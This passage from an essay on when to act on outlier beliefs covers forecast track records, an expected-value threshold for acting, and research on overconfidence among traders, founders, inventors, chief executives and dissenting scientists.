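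Company leaders' records depend a lot on how strictly one scores them. An anonymous website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), scores forecasts by their stated deadlines, and by August 2026 it had marked only one of five bold AI forecasts as correct. The misses included forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd judges more generously, allowing a delay of up to a year. Both standards can be useful, because listening to the company leaders would have helped someone deciding whether to take AI seriously, but not someone who had to be ready by a particular date.

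### What separates the good outliers from the bad

Reasons for a success are easy to find afterwards, and nobody seems to have tested these explanations on new predictions. Luu faced this problem in his review. He took the futurists from an independent list but had to pick accurate predictors from memory, which he admits may have biased his conclusions.

The clearest difference between accurate and inaccurate forecasters is knowledge of the field. The most accurate people in Luu's review, including the programmer Steve Yegge and Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject deeply and had information that outsiders lacked. Yegge, who got 50% right, drew on what people at Amazon and Google knew. The futurists mostly applied one big idea to subjects they knew only superficially, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did. When Dixon was right about computers, the reasons he gave were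 usually wrong. For example, he correctly predicted that people would back up their data online, but he thought they would do so to avoid using thousands of floppy disks, when larger portable disks were already common.

Knowledge of the field doesn't guarantee success, as the hydrogen forecasts show. A good dissenter also needs a reason why everyone else could be wrong, which is different from an argument for their own view. Predictions based on exponential growth show this most clearly, because the people who raised the alarm about COVID-19 early, the optimists about AI and the failed futurists all made them. In early 2020, officials who dismissed the alarm rarely explained what would stop the growth. But when Kurzweil predicted that computers would improve at an ever-accelerating rate, chip engineers knew what would stop it. They already expected the rapid gains of the time to be temporary,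 and knew that shrinking transistors would soon no longer speed up computers at the old rate. According to Luu, lecturers were teaching this to undergraduates.

Kurzweil changed the data to suit his curve. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, when the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. From this he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year of life expectancy every year, so people's remaining lifespan would stop shrinking.

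It also matters whether people recorded their dissent in advance and kept to what they wrote. In 2001, Kurzweil said a breakthrough in life expectancy was ten years away, but by 2016 he was predicting it for 2029. Todd's forecasts for the panel had dates and numbers, so by the end of 2025 he could see that he had underestimated the speed of progress and correct his later forecasts. After a survey in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the wider panel had raised its expectations too. The early alarm about COVID-19 is harder to learn from because Kuhn told the story two years later, and nobody listed the other diseases that the same people on Twitter had panicked about.

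## What it costs to be too confident or too cautious

In January 2020, someone who thought the disease in Wuhan had only a 5% chance of emptying the shops could still have been wise to buy some beans. If nothing happened, they could eat the beans. The same 5% chance would not have justified quitting a job and moving to a bunker.

Whether people should act on an outlier belief depends on what they would gain if it is right and lose if it is wrong, as well as on how sure they are of it. They can think it is probably wrong and still have good reason to act on it, if the gain would be much larger than the loss.

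### When to act on an unlikely belief

Suppose that acting on a belief brings a gain of *G* if it is right and a loss of *L* if it is wrong, and that doing nothing brings neither. If the belief has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than zero when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the beans would waste $10 when there is no shortage and save $490 worth of trouble when there is one, they are worth buying when the chance of a shortage is above 10 / 500, or 2%. If moving to the bunker would cost $30,000 in lost pay and be worth $100,000 in a disaster, the threshold is 30,000 / 130,000, or about 23%. A person who puts the chance at 5% should therefore buy the beans but not move to the bunker.

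When the gain is five times the loss, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%. Consider again the woman whose outlier beliefs prove right 10% of the time, but who remembers a hit rate of 25%. The table shows what she would gain or lose on average each time she acted on one, as a multiple of her stake:

| Gain if right | Threshold | Average result at 25% (what she expects) | Average result at 10% (what she gets) |
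|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the stake | 50% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 times the stake | 17% | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 20 times the stake | 5% | +4.25 | +1.1 |

In the middle row, her faulty memory leads her to the wrong choice. If she stakes $1,000 on each of her 40 beliefs, she expects to make $20,000 but loses $16,000. In the other rows she makes the right choice anyway, because the threshold isn't between 10% and 25%. Her error changes her choice only when the gain is between three and nine times the loss.

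At the recall rates measured in investors and students, her 10% would feel like 17% at most, which is only borderline for a fivefold gain.

She could also do better by acting on only some of her beliefs. If she can pick out ten that include three of the four good ones, acting on those ten would earn her $8,000.

### Which mistake is more expensive

Kuhn thinks the hidden losses from underconfidence are larger than the visible ones from overconfidence. The formula partly supports him. Someone who wrongly acts on a belief loses at most *L* on average, if the belief has no chance of being right, while someone who wrongly holds back can miss as much as *G*, if the belief is certain to be right. If *G* is five times *L*, the largest average loss from caution is five times the largest from boldness.

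But most mistakes are not worst cases. At a fivefold gain, a person whose beliefs are right 10% of the time loses an average of 0.4 of the stake by acting, while a person whose beliefs are right 25% of the time misses an average gain of 0.5 by holding back. These losses are almost the same size, so it matters how common each kind of person is. If nine people in ten have the lower hit rate, persuading all ten to act once would lose the nine a total of 3.6 stakes on average and earn the tenth 0.5. Kuhn accepts that most attempts to outdo simple rules fail, which makes such a mix plausible.

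His claim also assumes that a person can lose only a limited amount. Readers of his essay pointed out that this isn't always true, and one gave the example of short selling. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. If she sells at $100, she can't make more than $100, but her possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Suppose the share becomes worthless nine times in ten and rises to $1,500 the other time. She is right 90% of the time but loses $50 on average.

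She could have bought a put option instead, which is the right to sell the share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the option cost $10, she could never lose more than $10. But she would earn nothing from a crash after that date, so she would also have to be right about the timing. Another reader quoted an old saying among short sellers that the market can stay irrational longer than they can stay solvent.

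Sometimes other people bear the loss. The reader who gave the short-selling example had in mind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 after using its customers' money. Suppose a founder would gain five times her stake if her theory about the market were right, but would lose her stake and ten times as much of her customers' money if it were wrong. Counting only her own money, she should act if the theory has more than a 17% chance of being right. Counting her customers' money too, the loss would be 11 times her stake, so the theory would need more than a 69% chance.

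The reader added that a bold decision can lead to worse ones. Someone who has tied their reputation to a company may feel strong pressure to commit fraud to save it, so a loss that looked limited at the start may grow. Another reader made a similar point about ordinary startups, where failure hurts much more once the company has offices, investors and employees who need their pay.

A third problem is that some bets can't be repeated. Suppose someone with $10,000 has ideas that each have a 25% chance of earning a profit of five times the stake, and otherwise lose the stake. If they put all their money into one idea, they have a 75% chance of losing everything. If they put $1,000 into each of ten unrelated ideas, they have a 76% chance of at least two successes, which is enough to come out ahead. The average profit is $5,000 in both cases. Venture capitalists can spread their money like this,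 but someone choosing a career usually can't.

Kuhn's advice is best suited to small, repeatable attempts at something valuable, such as applying for an ambitious job. One of his readers uses it for arguments, stating uncertain opinions boldly online because if he is wrong, people correct him and he learns something.

### Traders and new businesses

Boldness usually costs money when it leads people to trade shares frequently. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year and the average household earned 16.4%, but the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the most active traders.

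Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence explains why people trade so much. But Bonaparte and Cooper (2010), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, note that all the households earned about the same before costs. The active traders weren't especially bad at choosing shares, but they paid to keep swapping shares for others that did no better. Bonaparte and Cooper also found that neither a model of rational traders nor several models of overconfident ones fitted the facts. Overconfidence is still a plausible cause, since the investors who looked up their old returns wanted to trade less afterwards, but some people may just enjoy trading.

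Researchers have also tested whether overconfidence makes people start too many businesses. In the best-known experiment, which Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published in 1999, each player had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for a few winners, who shared $50. Everyone else who entered lost their $10. With room for four winners, for example, the entrants as a group made no profit once nine had joined. In some rounds chance determined the players' ranks, and in others their scores on puzzles or a quiz did.

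More players entered when rank depended on skill, and entry was highest when they had volunteered knowing this. Players correctly predicted that too many people would enter, but many entered anyway, apparently because they expected to beat the others. They seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

The result may not generalize. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions contained only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill led to more entry. People who had volunteered to compete on skill entered less often, mainly because the women, who did worse on a quiz about sport and current events, sensibly stayed out. In another experiment, using addition problems, betting on skill made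 no difference.

In an experiment by Moore and others (2007), which Collins describes in *Overconfidence*, too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. Moore and Healy found the same pattern in their quizzes. So people may be too cautious about ventures that also put off their rivals.

### Founders and inventors

People who start businesses are often far too hopeful. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey of 3,000 American entrepreneurs in which a third put their odds of success at ten out of ten, although they gave similar businesses much lower odds. Half of the American startups founded between 1976 and 2001 had closed or otherwise exited within four years, and 70% had within ten.

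The average payoff for founders can look attractive even when the typical result is poor, because a few do extremely well. Among about 22,000 venture-backed American startups, the founders' shares averaged $5.8 million in value but ended up worth nothing in almost three-quarters of cases. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who analysed these companies, calculated that a person with a normal dislike of risk should turn down such a deal, especially as founders also accept a low salary.

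That doesn't prove that founders misjudge their chances. Many say they value being their own boss, and if they do, they gain more than money from starting a business. In their review, Åstebro and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle how much of the behaviour comes from overconfidence, a taste for risk or the pleasure of independence. But optimism does seem to lower founders' earnings. In a British study that followed people from employment into self-employment, those who had been too optimistic about their earnings as employees later earned less from their own businesses than pessimists did.

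Inventors provide better evidence than famous successes do, because researchers can count the failures. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) examined 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, so about 30, or fewer than 3% of all the inventions, at least broke even. Six returned more than 1,400%, and because of them, an investor who had backed every invention would have earned 11.4% a year before tax. That is more than a safe investment would pay, but less than the long-run return on risky shares or early-stage venture capital funds.

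So an inventor with one invention will almost certainly lose money, while someone with a share in all of them would do reasonably well. The figures support Kuhn's point that a few outliers can pay for many failures, but not his belief that the gains are large enough to make boldness the cheaper mistake, at least for the people who take the risk.

Inventors can limit their losses by stopping, but many don't. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) examines Canadian inventors who had paid an advisory centre to assess their ideas. After the centre advised them to give up, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. According to follow-up data, they gained little or nothing. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and an inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. A person who expects to lose at most $10,000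 should therefore decide in advance what would make them stop.

The inventors' optimism affected whether they carried on, but their overconfidence in their own judgement, which the researchers measured with a general-knowledge test, did not. Optimism differs from overconfidence in that optimists expect good things to happen, including things they can't control.

Overprecision may discourage people from trying new things. Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment in which students and managers ran a virtual ice cream stand and could adjust the existing strategy or try a completely different one. Those who gave overly narrow ranges for their answers to trivia questions experimented less and earned less. Someone who is sure they know the best approach has no reason to test another. So people can follow Kuhn's advice to try ambitious things without becoming surer of their beliefs, and becoming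 surer could make them less likely to follow it.

### Overconfident chief executives

The best evidence in favour of overconfidence comes from large companies. Researchers often classify chief executives as overconfident if they keep options to buy their company's shares long after they could have cashed them in at a profit. An executive's wealth and career already depend largely on the company, so the usual advice is to cash them in.

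Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents, and more citations to those patents, for the same research spending, but only in innovative industries. An earlier draft also reported that these companies didn't have lower sales or profitability.

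Overconfident executives buy more companies and do worse on those deals. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, found that the odds of an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If a typical executive had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15% chance. The stock market also reacts worse to overconfident executives' deals. Malmendier and Tate argue that these executives overpay because they overestimate what they can do with the companies they buy.

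Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Shareholders own parts of many companies and can afford a failed research project in one of them, but an executive has only one job to lose and may avoid risks that shareholders would want taken. Overconfidence offsets some of that caution. Buying another company may appeal to an executive's ego, so there is less caution to offset.

Burkhard, Siren and colleagues (2023), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, combined 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because they took more risks. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, used 50 samples and found a correlation of 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the differences in performance between companies. They expect the correlation to range from −0.07 to 0.32 across most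 settings, so in some places overconfidence probably goes with slightly worse results.

The effect varies by country. Miao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 in countries whose cultures value assertiveness and 0.05 in others. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025), in *Governance beyond borders*, analysed 116 results and also found that the effect depends on national conditions. They looked at how well countries govern companies, how effective boards are and how well the law protects shareholders.

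These studies have two weaknesses as evidence for being bolder. An executive may keep her options because she has good reason to think the company will do well, not because she is overconfident. And people become chief executives after a series of successes, so the studies leave out everyone whose overconfidence ended their career early. This second problem applies less to the store managers who overrated their rankings, and their overconfidence wasn't associated with worse performance either. But their job was familiar, and a wrong guess about their ranking had little effect on how they did it.

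### When others benefit from a failed dissenter

A belief can be a bad bet for the person who holds it and still be useful to everyone else. Suppose 20 researchers each pursue a different unpopular idea with a 5% chance of being right. About 19 of them will probably waste years, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the ideas is right.

The history of stomach ulcers shows why a field can need such people. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause ulcers.

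Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that seems better and shares the results. If early results happen to make the better method look worse, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that a group avoids this mistake more often if its members hear about fewer of each other's results, or if they start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. But when he combined the two, the scientists never came to agree on the better method, so stubborn people benefit a field only if they eventually give up when they are wrong.

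Hirshleifer and colleagues cite a similar argument about business by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch. An overconfident entrepreneur who tries something new shows others whether it works, which they can't learn from someone who copies everyone else. The entrepreneur pays for the experiment and competitors can use the result for free, so without some overconfidence there may be too few experiments.

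None of this makes the dissenters' confidence accurate. If each of the 20 researchers is 50% sure of being right, their estimates imply ten successes, but there will probably be about one. Anyone deciding whether to believe them should still give each a 5% chance of being right. The field benefits from their work, and they could do the same work while admitting that it will probably fail.

Lewis conceded that few people may be able to spend years on a theory they doubt. But the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the desire for credit can spread researchers across different approaches. Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem, and the standard approach has a 60% chance of working while an unpopular one has 10%. If all ten use the standard approach and each is equally likely to get there first, each has a 6% chance of winning the credit.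 A scientist who switches to the unpopular approach has a 10% chance, so an ambitious one will switch even without overrating that approach. The chance that somebody solves the problem then rises from 60% to 64%, as long as nine people are as likely as ten to make the standard approach work.

Acting on an unconventional belief can be reasonable when the dissenter bears the consequences of being wrong, as when a scientist loses years of work. It is much harder to justify when the consequences fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as children left unvaccinated because a parent is sure the vaccine is dangerous. The parent could have checked that belief against the evidence without putting the children at risk.
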